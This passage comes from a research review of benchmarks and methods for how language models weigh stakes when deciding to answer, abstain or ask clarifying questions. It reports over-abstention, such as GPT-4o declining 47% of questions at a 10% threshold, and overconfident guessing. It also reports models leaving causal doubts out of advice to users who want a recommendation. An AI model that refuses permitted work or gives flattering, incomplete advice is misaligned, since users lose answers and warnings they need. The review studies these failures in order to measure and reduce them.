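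Wang and colleagues then applied the rule for the models, using each model's stated confidence to calculate what it would have scored if it had abstained whenever that confidence was below the threshold. They divided the scores by 1 + λ to make different penalties comparable. These are the results for GPT-5-mini on the two harder sets, averaged over penalties of 10 and above.

| GPT-5-mini | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Score from its own decisions | Score with the rule applied |
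|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 67% | 58 points | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPQA Diamond | 86% | 9 points | −0.181 | +0.007 |

Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right. The ten models were very poorly calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam, with errors ranging from 47 to 85 points.

The rule improved every model's score on that exam, but all ten still finished below zero, the score for never answering. The gain therefore shows that the models should have answered far fewer questions, but not that their stated confidence was good enough to identify which ones to answer. GPQA Diamond provides slightly better evidence, because most models were better calibrated on it and three finished just above zero. At these penalties a right answer adds at most 0.09, so even a perfect score would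 look small. On the school mathematics, the rule slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score, apparently because the model was underconfident and the rule discarded correct answers.

The wording of the test may also have encouraged the models to answer. Both versions of the prompt included the instruction "Provide your best answer", which partly conflicts with an invitation to abstain.

### Later models and different wording

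RiskEval's models date from 2025, and tests of other models have found that some respond more to the stakes, though not by the right amount. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) summarises several of these tests. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models how confident they had to be to answer. The models abstained more as this threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% all four scored worse than if they had never answered. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o abstained too often at a low threshold, declining to answer 47% of questions when it only needed to be 10% sure.

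Moon's experiments suggest that wording can matter much more than the penalty. They used small and medium-sized open models, mainly twelve versions of four models taken from different stages of training. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should increase it.

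Moon's results show why an evaluation needs at least two penalties. A developer who saw only the jump from 20% to 91% might conclude that the model had become careful about stakes. The evaluation should also check whether the model answers any question at the higher penalty that it declined at the lower one. In one of the twelve versions, the model's decisions were inconsistent in this way on about 40% of questions.

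Moon also tested whether the models were failing to judge their own confidence or failing to use it, by showing them their answer together with the probability that it was correct. The models then only had to compare that probability with the threshold, but the threshold still had very little effect. They responded to it somewhat more when Moon gave them the same numbers without a question. This suggests that the comparison itself is only part of the difficulty, at least for models of this size.

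Applying the threshold from outside worked better, after correcting for the models' overconfidence. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, used questions with known answers to convert its response into a realistic probability, and kept the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. The models answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50%, this method scored clearly higher than the "I abstain" line, but at 75% the difference was too small to be sure of.

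The correction also has to suit the questions. When Moon worked out the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another on more obscure subjects, the result at the 75% threshold was worse than never answering. An assistant's users ask about almost anything, so a developer would probably need to check such a correction separately for medicine, travel, law and other subjects.

### What stated confidence measures

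An outside rule works well only if the confidence it uses is reliable. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that models' stated confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. In the first stage of the experiment, a model answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing that there would be a second stage. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain, which would show the user "I don't know".

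Kumaran compared how well a model's confidence predicted whether its answer was right and whether the model later committed to it. The correctness score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The commitment score compares answers the model kept with those it withdrew in the same way. A score of 0.5 means confidence predicts no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For four models that answered without reasoning at length first, confidence stated on a labelled scale scored between 0.53 and 0.65 for correctness, and typically about 0.13 higher for commitment.

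The probability that a model assigned internally to its chosen option predicted correctness better, at 0.62 to 0.80, and predicted commitment about equally well. The gap for stated confidence also appeared in four reasoning models. In Gemma 4, Kumaran found an internal pattern linked to stated confidence and showed that changing it altered how often the model abstained.

So a model's stated confidence of 90% may mean something closer to "I would stand by this" than "nine in ten answers like this are right". This could help explain why the rule did so poorly on Humanity's Last Exam. Developers can often use the model's internal probabilities instead, but many users of commercial models can't see them.

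*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also presents evidence that confidence affects whether models abstain. These findings may be compatible with RiskEval, where confidence seemed to have no influence on decisions, because confidence can determine which answers a model withdraws first without the model withdrawing more of them when the penalty rises. Asking for the decision separately may also help. The models Kumaran tested abstained on between 6% and 83% of questions, depending on the model and the question set, and always abstained more often after wrong answers than right ones.

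### How often leading models guess

The company Artificial Analysis publishes figures for much newer models. Its test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, asks factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software engineering. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. It estimates how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

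The figures below come from that page and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). "Effort" is the setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
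| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

Capable models evidently do not have to guess often. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had also fallen, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy, although those figures come from an older set of questions.

The guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all questions. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right, the highest of any model, and had a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of its answers were wrong and it gave partial answers or none to the other 9%. Its guessing rate was therefore roughly 57%. A model that gets few questions right can still have a low rate if it usually declines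 to answer the rest. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%.

Subtracting wrong answers from right ones sets the penalty λ at 1, and a different penalty could change which model comes first. Suppose a hypothetical model got 60% right and 2% wrong, and declined the rest. At λ = 1 it would score 58, well behind Claude Fable 5.2's 67. At λ = 10 it would score 40, while Fable would score about 79 − 120 = −41. Fable would be the better choice for someone who can easily check the answers, but the hypothetical model might be better for someone who has to act on them unchecked. A guessing rate at a single penalty can't show whether either model would adapt to its user.

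### Points and real consequences

These tests may not predict how an assistant would handle a real decision, because losing points in a quiz harms nobody and users almost never state a penalty. Users mention an allergy or a wedding, and the assistant has to work out how serious a mistake would be. Models do pick up some of these cues. They gave stronger medical advice for urgent cases and nearly always added warnings when asked about household dangers. A model could therefore ignore a stated penalty of λ = 100 and still be careful about a drug dose.

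But that care may depend on the topic sounding dangerous. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested a less obvious danger, mistaking a correlation for a cause. In one of its six scenarios, firms that had adopted AI had labour costs 15% lower on average, but they may also have differed from other firms in size and industry. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, each answered two versions of every scenario ten times, giving 480 responses. One version asked them to examine the data academically "from the perspective of causal relationships", and the other asked for advice on a management decision.

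Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of the academic responses included a specific reason to doubt the causal claim, compared with 6.7% to 18.3% of the advisory ones. In the five scenarios where the user wanted a recommendation or help justifying one, only 1 of 200 responses included the doubt. The exception was a scenario where the user asked how to judge whether to adopt AI, in which three of the models raised the doubt every time. When asked in one sentence to reconsider the causal relationships, the models raised the doubt in 71.4% to 100% of the cases where they had first omitted it.

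The comparison is less dramatic than it looks because the prompt in the academic version practically requested the doubt. The experiment shows that models which can identify a serious flaw in the evidence often don't mention it when someone wants a plan. It doesn't show that higher stakes make models less careful. One of the models also graded all the responses, though Okumura checked 50 of them and agreed with 90% of the grades. Since the evidence was weak in every scenario, a model that attached the same warning to everything could have received full marks.

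Some of these doubts may also have been immaterial. A firm considering a cheap trial of AI could reasonably go ahead whether or not AI caused the savings, but a firm about to cut 15% of its staff would need to know first. Okumura didn't vary the decision in this way, so the results can't show whether the models would have responded differently to the two firms.

Quiz penalties are useful because they define the right decision exactly, which business scenarios don't. They also make the task easier by telling the model how much an error matters. A model that ignores stated consequences seems unlikely to work out unstated ones, so it would have to rely on learned associations such as "drugs are dangerous". These would fail when the danger lies in a detail of the user's situation. A better test would keep the evidence the same and change only the consequences, for example by asking about the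 same postal route for a birthday card, an ordinary parcel and a wedding dress. It should include cases where higher stakes make the right choice clear, so that a model can't pass just by adding more warnings whenever more is at risk.

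## Benchmarks that compute which missing facts matter

To grade an assistant's judgment about which doubts to raise, a researcher has to know which doubts were material. The studies so far used correctness, urgency or a stated penalty as a substitute. People asked to label each doubt may disagree, and a fact can sound vital without making any difference. In planning problems, a program called a solver can check whether a missing fact matters. It looks for the best plan, such as a delivery route or staff rota, with the fact and again without it. If the same plan is best both times, the fact didn't matter to the plan.

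### An operator who knows more than the records

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark built on this idea, with 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles, rostering nurses and blending sweets. An AI agent receives a short request and the organisation's records, which are incomplete or out of date. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows the missing facts. For example, a truck may have broken down that morning, or the vans may have a load limit that all the staff know but nobody wrote down. The agent can question the operator before submitting a plan, and a program scores the plan against the true facts.

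The operator answers only questions about a specific object. It will answer "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?" but not "Any other constraints?", because one open question would otherwise reveal everything. The rule is necessary for the test, but it also rules out open questions that a sensible assistant would ask. If asked "Has anything changed today?", a real dispatcher might well mention the broken truck.

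A plan that nobody could carry out is *infeasible* and has a loss of 1. For any other plan, the loss is the extra cost or missing profit compared with the best plan, as a fraction of the best plan's cost or profit, and it can't exceed 1. If the best route costs £200 and the agent's route costs £230, the loss is 0.15. The main score uses only the agent's first plan, because an agent that asked nothing can still learn from a rejection that something is wrong. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, asked fewer than one question per task on average, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 once it could revise rejected plans.

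### Measuring a fact by regret

Suppose the agent already knows a set S of the hidden facts, and h is another one. Let θ_S be the planning problem as it stands with only the facts in S added to the records, and θ_S∪{h} the same problem with h added as well. If ℓ(x; θ) is the loss of plan x in problem θ, the regret of not knowing h is

Δ_h(S) = min over plans x of max{ ℓ(x; θ_S), ℓ(x; θ_S∪{h}) }

The solver calculates each plan's loss in both versions of the problem and keeps the larger one. The regret is the smallest of these larger losses, known in statistics as *minimax regret*. It is the most the agent could lose with the safest plan if it doesn't find out about h, and it is zero if one plan is best in both versions.

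If the late-delivery rate for the shop owner's parcel may be 5% or 25%, standard post costs £17.50 or £47.50 on average, and express costs £30 either way. Standard costs 58% more than express at the higher rate, while express costs 71% more than standard at the lower one. Standard is therefore the safer choice, and the regret is 0.58. If the possible rates are 5% and 10%, standard is cheaper at both, so the regret and the value of information are both zero, and the disagreement over the rate is immaterial by either measure.

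Minimax regret, however, doesn't depend on probability. It would still be 0.58 if there were only a 1% chance that the higher rate was right, even though settling the disagreement would then save the owner less than 18p on average. A positive regret shows that a fact could matter, but not that a sensible agent would have asked about it.

A fact can affect how well the user does without changing what the user should do. In the sweet-blending task, the highest possible profit is $2,800, but it would have been $3,250 if the recorded price of glucose syrup had still been right. The price change costs the factory $450, but its regret is zero because the same blend is best at either price. With the old maltose price, the highest possible profit would have been $5,110. The change in the maltose price does alter the best blend, but its regret is only 0.093 because no plan could have avoided most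 of the fall in profit.

### Facts that matter only together

Because a fact's regret depends on what else the agent knows, Tang and colleagues calculate it twice. *Standalone regret* is for an agent that knows only the records, and *conditional regret* is for one that knows every other hidden fact. In one task, two vehicles take passengers from door to door:

| Hidden fact | Standalone regret | Conditional regret |
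|---|---:|---:|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, not 11:40 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No ride may last more than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

Going by the records alone, the agent can find a best plan in which every ride is short enough, so the 25-minute limit changes nothing. Once the other hidden facts apply, every best plan includes a longer ride, so the limit rules them all out. An agent that compared each doubt with the records one at a time would never ask about the limit. The return time for vehicle 1, by contrast, matters a great deal on its own but hardly at all to an agent that knows the other hidden facts, presumably because those facts already change the plan in the same way.

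These two calculations leave out all the states of knowledge in between, and Tang and colleagues warn that a zero holds only for the state in which they checked it. Suppose the shop owner's records omit three facts: a cheap local courier takes parcels under two kilograms, this parcel is heavier than its label says, and the courier is on strike. The weight is immaterial to an assistant that has only the records, because they list no courier. It is also immaterial to one that has every other fact, because the courier is on strike. But an assistant that has been told about the courier but not the strike has good reason to ask about the weight.

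### Twins

Vehicle 2's return time is a *twin* of vehicle 1's. A twin has the same form as a fact that matters but concerns a different object, and both its regrets are zero. Ask2Decide has 95 twins and 131 facts with a positive conditional regret. An agent that asks about whatever sounds important should ask about both kinds at roughly the same rate, while one that works out what its plan depends on should mostly ask about the facts that matter.

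Four models took the test. The last two columns show the shares of relevant facts and twins that they asked about before submitting a first plan.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans infeasible | Loss of first plan | Loss when given every fact | Relevant facts asked about | Twins asked about |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 39% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 36% | 31% |
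| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 36% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 2% | 0% |

When the models received every hidden fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were infeasible. They could mostly do the planning, but they didn't uncover the facts they needed for it.

The three models that regularly asked questions slightly favored relevant facts, learning 39% to 52% of them and 32% to 41% of the twins. These figures include facts the operator volunteered. Each model attempted each task only once, and the margins of error are wide. GPT-6.1 Sol's range is 42% to 63% for relevant facts and 30% to 53% for twins.

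On 17 larger tasks, with many flights, ships or work orders to track, the preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task, which covered 24% of the relevant facts and 21% of the twins. Gemini and DeepSeek asked about slightly more of the twins than of the relevant facts. GPT-6.1 Sol's average loss on these tasks was 0.88 when it had to ask and 0.07 when it had all the facts, so the size of the planning problem doesn't explain the high loss.

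The results are good evidence that these models choose their questions poorly, but they don't show how much better the models could have done, because no person or ideal program took the agent's role. An agent can discover that vehicle 1's return time matters by making a draft plan and checking which recorded times it relies on, but this won't reveal a rule the records never mention, such as the ride limit. The agent also has little idea how likely each record is to be wrong.

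### Simulated users and real ones

Researchers usually have a language model play the user, because people are too expensive for thousands of test conversations. To see what difference this makes, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. When an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. For an ordinary simulated user, the figure was only 7%. An agent tested with a simulated user can therefore submit a careless plan and wait for the correction. If the test scores only the final result, this would make the agent's judgment look better than it is.

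Although the simulated user was easier in some ways, the same agent on the same tasks produced more infeasible first plans with it (48.5%) than with people (32.9%). After revisions, 6.1% of plans were infeasible with the simulated user and 7.6% with people. Tang and colleagues used the human sessions to build a more realistic simulated operator, which withheld the correcting fact 48% of the time, and used it to compare the four models.

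The human figure may not apply to real workplaces either. The participants weren't dispatchers or nurses but read the hidden facts from notes, and the software could show them whether a plan would work. Someone who knew the job might explain the problem more readily, or might be too busy to explain it.

### Other sources of labels

Before Ask2Decide, *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) obtained exact labels from small puzzles in logic, planning and school mathematics. In most of them, one missing value is enough to solve the puzzle, and the model picks a question from a list. If a problem says Janet had some eggs and ate one, the model should ask how many she had at first. The mathematics problems also had details removed that don't affect the answer, so a model can't succeed by asking about any missing detail. Some planning puzzles are a small test of materiality. Part of the starting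 position is unknown, but the same shortest plan works regardless, so the right choice is "No questions needed".

The best models of early 2025 scored above 90% on QuestBench's math problems but no more than 50% on its logic and planning problems. Those scores are now out of date, but a finding about the logic puzzles may still hold. Excluding the puzzles that a model couldn't solve even with full information hardly changed how often it picked the right question, so picking the right question seems to require more than the ability to solve the puzzle. QuestBench's labels are binary, though, because each puzzle is either solvable or not. An assistant can usually complete a real request by guessing, so it also needs to know how much harm a wrong guess would do.

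OR-Clarify relies on human judgment instead. In *Ask Before You Optimize*, Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed 178 facts from 100 business planning problems and counted a fact as critical if it could change the mathematical description of the problem. Annotators then graded how serious each gap was. For example, they gave the highest grade to whether a delivery vehicle must return to its depot and the lowest to whether journeys may run past midnight. Each of the four models compared recovered all of the more serious missing facts in fewer than 60% of its attempts. The models also made between 0.4 and 0.7 silent assumptions per attempt, treating a missing fact as settled without checking it.

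A fact can change the description of a problem without changing the best plan. Twenty of the twins in Ask2Decide add a new constraint, so they would probably be critical under OR-Clarify's definition. OR-Clarify's standard is therefore looser than Ask2Decide's. Similarly, the Supreme Court's test in *TSC* covers facts that wouldn't have changed the vote.

OR-Clarify has no twins, so the main sign of needless questions is the total number asked. Ge and colleagues tested a method that keeps a running list of gaps. With multiple-choice questions, it raised the share of attempts that recovered all the serious facts from 51% to 68%, but the average number of questions rose from 2.4 to 10. By their counts, it asked about 25 extra questions for each extra fact recovered. Some of those questions may have been reasonable but missing from the benchmark, though a user would probably have lost patience.

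Where there is no solver, researchers can find out which missing details matter by trial and error. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from long office, programming and data tasks and ran AI agents several times on each altered task. They labelled a missing detail *outcome-critical* if every attempt failed, *divergent* if some attempts succeeded but the results varied, and *benign* if the agents reliably succeeded. Of the 285 tasks they published, 70 are benign and can serve as controls. In their tests, GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and Gemini models too few.

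This approach works for any task with a clear test of success, but the labels depend on the agents. If they all guess that a report should be a PDF, and the test requires one, the missing file format is labeled benign, even though it would matter to a user who wanted a spreadsheet.

### Labels from enforcement cases

Regulators have already decided which facts were material in some cases. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *AuditFraudBench*, used SEC enforcement records to find 294 passages from company reports that misled investors, often by leaving out something important. They asked a model whether each passage was misleading, and accuracy ranged from 4% to 25%. In one example, the newspaper company Tribune reported that its revenue had risen 2%, or $131 million, without mentioning that two of its papers had faked their circulation figures. DeepSeek V4 Flash rated the passage factual and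 straightforward.

Liu and colleagues describe the main weakness they found in GPT-5.5 as "omission blindness". The model checked the passage for false statements but not for what might be missing. But it was given only the passage, and an honest newspaper company could have written the same sentence about its revenue. Even an expert auditor couldn't have inferred the circulation fraud from that passage.

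All 294 passages were misleading, so a model that always answered "misleading" would have scored 100%. In a related task, the models judged whether managers had correctly explained a change in profit. None of the 34 explanations was correct, and the models scored between 97% and 100%. The gap between the two tasks may mostly reflect which answer the models give by default. A fairer test would include similar passages from honest companies and tell the model what each company knew, so that the model could judge whether an omission was misleading.

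### Coding benchmarks that count needless questions

Several 2026 benchmarks for programming agents penalise both missed and needless questions. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and created three to five gaps in each by removing information or making it vague or contradictory. *Recall* is the share of gaps that the agent asks about, and *precision* is the share of its questions that concern a gap. The score, Ask-F1, combines them:

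Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The models completed 75% to 89% of the tasks with full information, but 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex asked questions about 14% of the missing facts and Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61%, although just over half of each model's questions were on target.

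Many gaps became visible only after work began. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database task but not look at the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. This limits how far an agent can follow OpenAI's advice to settle the most consequential uncertainties at the start.

Ask-F1 also uses a fixed trade-off between unnecessary questions and missed gaps, regardless of how much harm each does. Suppose a task has four gaps. One agent asks four questions and finds two gaps, while another asks twelve and finds all four. Both have an Ask-F1 of 50%. But an agent must close every gap to complete a HiL-Bench task, so only the second can succeed. The second agent is much better if a question takes a minute of the user's time and a failed task wastes an hour, but the first may be better if the user can fix a wrong program in five minutes.

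Every HiL-Bench task is missing information, so an agent that asks nothing is always wrong. A proper test for false flags also needs some complete tasks. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed one to three details from each of 419 programming problems and gave agents more credit for asking about them early. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, also tested agents on 80 complete problems, where any question counts as a false flag. When both ran on the same fairly small model, the coding agents Claude Code and OpenHands asked a question on 5% and 32.5% of the complete problems, respectively.

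Claude Code looks more selective, but with this model it also asked about only 6% of the missing details, so it mostly just didn't ask. Asking often doesn't prove good judgment either. *CLEAT* (2026), a paper on training agents to ask questions, reports that methods which asked about a similar share of vague requests could differ substantially in how accurately they judged when a question was needed.

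CONTRA, a method for choosing questions, uses a test of materiality similar to the solver's. For each possible question, a model writes three programs that assume one plausible answer and three that assume another. All six run on the same inputs. If at least two programs in each group agree on an output, and the two groups' outputs differ for at least one input, the answer affects what the program does. The test can miss a difference that none of the inputs reveals.

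Even details that human annotators chose as key may not matter much to the result. With CONTRA, GPT-5.5 asked about 37% of the missing details, up from 15%, but the share of its programs that passed the final tests rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. The model may have usually guessed the details correctly without asking, or many programs may have failed for other reasons.

### Matched pairs for written answers

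Most caveats appear in written answers, where no solver can compute the best decision. Researchers could still use the idea of twins by writing pairs of requests that contain the same doubt but differ in one detail of the user's situation. Suppose two sources disagree about whether a museum closes at five or six. One user plans to arrive at a quarter past five, and another plans to arrive at two and stay an hour. The assistant should mention the disagreement to the first user but not to the second.

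A simple score is the share of material doubts the assistant raises minus the share of immaterial ones it raises. An assistant that always warns or never warns scores zero. One that raises 90% of the material doubts and 80% of the immaterial ones scores 10 points, while one that raises 60% and 10% scores 50. This score treats missing a material doubt and raising an immaterial one as equally bad, so researchers should publish both rates to let others weight the errors differently. Some pairs should follow the wedding dress example, where the doubt is immaterial in the version with the higher stakes.

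Some written answers contain a small calculation that can supply the labels, such as whether a train connection is long enough or a loan is affordable. For the rest, researchers would need experts, and asking them for decisions would probably work better than asking them to rate importance. Suppose a patient's kidney test is missing. One group of doctors could choose a treatment without the result, a second after reading that it was normal, and a third after reading that it was poor. If nearly all of them choose the same drug, the missing result wasn't material to that choice. This imitates the solver's comparison, and using separate groups keeps the doctors from guessing which detail is being tested. However, the method is expensive, and with small groups only large effects would give reliable labels. With ten doctors in each group, for example, a change from six choosing a drug to eight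 could easily be chance.

Experts can't supply a particular user's priorities, and they may overlook an option, as an assistant can. They will also disagree about close cases, as lawyers did over the share premium in *TSC*. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by stating the user's priorities in the request and leaving disputed pairs out of the score. But this makes the test easier than real conversations, in which the assistant has to work out what the user cares about and close cases are common.

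Language models can do much of the checking once people have set the labels. In ClarifyCodeBench, a model judge decided whether an agent's question matched one on the annotators' list. Fang and colleagues report that its agreement with human raters was 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That score doesn't measure whether a model can decide what belongs on the list, and a judge may miss the same things the assistant misses. The AI judges in Liang and colleagues' experiment also preferred answers with more hedged wording, so a judge with no list might reward caveats whether or not they are material.

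Researchers who list the missing facts in advance can't anticipate every material doubt. In HiL-Bench, any question that doesn't match a listed gap gets the reply "irrelevant question" and lowers the agent's precision. An assistant that noticed a real danger the researchers had missed would lose marks for mentioning it. Experts should therefore read at least a sample of the concerns that aren't on the list before anyone counts them as false alarms.

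## Assistants that calculate whether to ask

The models tested on Ask2Decide could plan well once they had every fact, but they were poor at choosing which facts to ask about. One remedy is to have a separate program make that choice by calculating what each possible question is worth, using estimates the model supplies. This needs no retraining, so a developer can use it with almost any model.

Some evidence favors having a program apply the rule over explaining the rule to the model. According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), capable models state informative probabilities, but their actions don't always fit those probabilities and the decision rule in the prompt, although stronger models' actions fit them better.

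### One round of the calculation

Dong and colleagues, whose formulas appeared earlier, built a program of this kind. Suppose a user wants a flight to London, and the assistant has found a cheap one that lands in the evening and a dearer one that lands in the morning. With invented numbers, the program would work like this:

1. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability, say 60% for a low price and 40% for a morning arrival.
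2. The program values booking now. Suppose the cheap flight is worth 10 points to a user who wants a low price and 2 to one who needs the morning arrival, while the early flight is worth 5 and 10. The averages are 6.8 for the cheap flight and 7 for the early one, so the program would book the early flight, even though the user probably cares more about price.
3. The model proposes a few questions, such as "Do you need to be there by noon?" and "Would you like a window seat?"
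4. The model predicts how each kind of user would reply to each question.
5. For each possible reply, the model re-estimates the probabilities as if the user had given it, and the program finds the best flight. A reply about noon would settle what the user wants, so the best flight would be worth 10 points either way. A reply about seats would leave the value at 7.
6. The program subtracts the value of booking now and the cost of asking. If a question costs 1 point, the one about noon has a net value of 2 and the one about seats −1.

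The program asks the question with the highest net value, updates the probabilities with the real reply and starts again. It books when no question has a net value above zero or it reaches its question limit. It asks only yes/no or multiple-choice questions to keep the fifth step manageable.

### Comparison with simpler rules

Dong and colleagues tested the program with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. In the first, the model guessed one of 100 animals from the answers to yes/no questions, for 1 point. In the second, it diagnosed one of 15 medical conditions, for 10 points, using real conversations between doctors and patients. In the third, it predicted which of three flights a user would prefer, given five earlier choices. In the fourth, it shopped in a simulated online store after the researchers had removed details such as size and colour from the request.

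They compared the program with a model that never asked, one that asked a fixed number of questions, one told to ask when it needed to, and one that asked until its stated confidence reached a threshold. For the fixed number and the threshold, they tried several settings and used whichever did best for each task and cost. This made the comparison demanding, since a developer wouldn't normally know the best setting in advance.

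A confidence threshold ignores the stakes. Two examples illustrate this, both with 0.05 points deducted per question. In the first, the model correctly guessed an alpaca after eight questions about an animal. It was only 55% confident, but more questions were no longer worth the deduction. A 90% threshold would have required nine more. In the second, a medical example, the model reached 90% confidence after nine questions, but its diagnosis was wrong. A right answer was worth ten times as much as in the animal example, so the program kept asking and corrected the diagnosis by the thirteenth question.

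These are the combined scores for animals and diagnoses with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Cost per question | Best simpler rule | Score with that rule | Score with the calculation |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0.00 | −0.96 |

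Dong and colleagues report that the calculation matched or beat the best simpler rule in 18 of 20 conditions. They don't list the 20, but their tables show five losses, including the two in the last rows above. The other three are small enough to be due to chance. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, asking up to 20 questions every time scored 14.40 on animals and diagnoses, against 14.14 for the calculation. In the shop, at a cost of 0.05, the calculation lost by 0.02 points with GPT-4.1 and 0.01 with Gemini. The largest win is also uncertain, because the table above gives the calculation a lead of 1.36 at a cost of 0.05, while another table for the same model, tasks and cost gives 0.26.

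Still, the program usually did about as well as a rule tuned in hindsight, which is useful to a developer who can't tune a rule for every task. Its losses when the penalty for asking was high are more informative. A program with accurate estimates asks only when it expects to gain more than the penalty, so on average it shouldn't do worse than one that never asks. The score of −0.96 suggests that the model overestimated the value of its questions.

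The animal game shows how this could happen. If all 100 animals are equally likely, a yes/no answer raises the chance of guessing correctly from 1% to 2%. The first question is therefore worth 0.01 points on its own, less than the 0.05-point penalty for asking it, so an accurate program that looked only one question ahead wouldn't ask it. That would be a mistake, because about seven good questions, with a total penalty of 0.35 points, can identify the animal and earn 1 point. In the published example, the program valued "Is the animal a mammal?" at 0.26 points. The overestimate may have helped by making up for looking only one question ahead, but with higher penalties it would lead to too many questions.

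### When the user can correct a mistake

OpenAI's preferred reply about colleges in Rochester is a guess that the user can correct. Dong and colleagues' program can't value that option properly because it treats every action as final. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes the possibility of correction in the calculation. Its method, REVOIR, calculates an answer's value as its expected immediate usefulness, plus the expected gain from trying again after a correction, minus the burden of the correction on the user.

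Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points and the assistant is 80% sure that the user means Rochester, New York. The user loses 1 point by replying to a question and 2 by correcting a wrong answer.

| Approach | Expected score |
|---|---:|
| Ask first | 10 − 1 = 9.0 |
| Answer, with no chance of correction | 0.8 × 10 = 8.0 |
| Answer, and the user corrects every mistake | 8 + 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 9.6 |
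| Answer, and the user notices half the mistakes | 8 + 0.1 × (10 − 2) = 8.8 |

Every user has to spend time answering a question, but only those who get a wrong guess have to spend time correcting it. So guessing is often better if mistakes are easy to notice and fix. Anyone can see that a list covers the wrong Rochester, but someone who is wrongly told that a pill is ibuprofen may have no reason to doubt it.

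REVOIR keeps a list of five possible meanings, written in ordinary language. The model scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the program turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It sets the chance of a correction at one minus the largest weight, which in effect assumes that users notice whenever the leading guess is wrong.

People may be less reliable than simulated users at noticing mistakes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked human raters to read finished conversations as if they had been the user. The raters were satisfied with 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected. In six of the disagreements, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users know their own intentions better than raters who have just read about them, but they can miss mistakes too.

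The first test used ambiguous factual questions and scored the final answers from 0 to 1. At one setting with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR asked an average of 4.4 questions when its answer was final. When the user could correct the answer, REVOIR asked 2.2 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its average score rose slightly, from 0.55 to 0.57. Without the calculation, the same model asked 3.8 questions when its answer was final, and 4.5 when the user could correct it, with 0.6 corrections. So only REVOIR took advantage of the chance to be corrected, though at its tightest limit on message length, the total number of questions and corrections rose slightly.

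The same experiment compared the value of information with information gain. At the highest word limit, a version of REVOIR designed only to reduce its uncertainty asked 9.1 questions and scored 0.54, while the standard version asked 5.6 and scored 0.55. As expected from the theory, many of the extra questions seem to have reduced the program's uncertainty without improving its answers.

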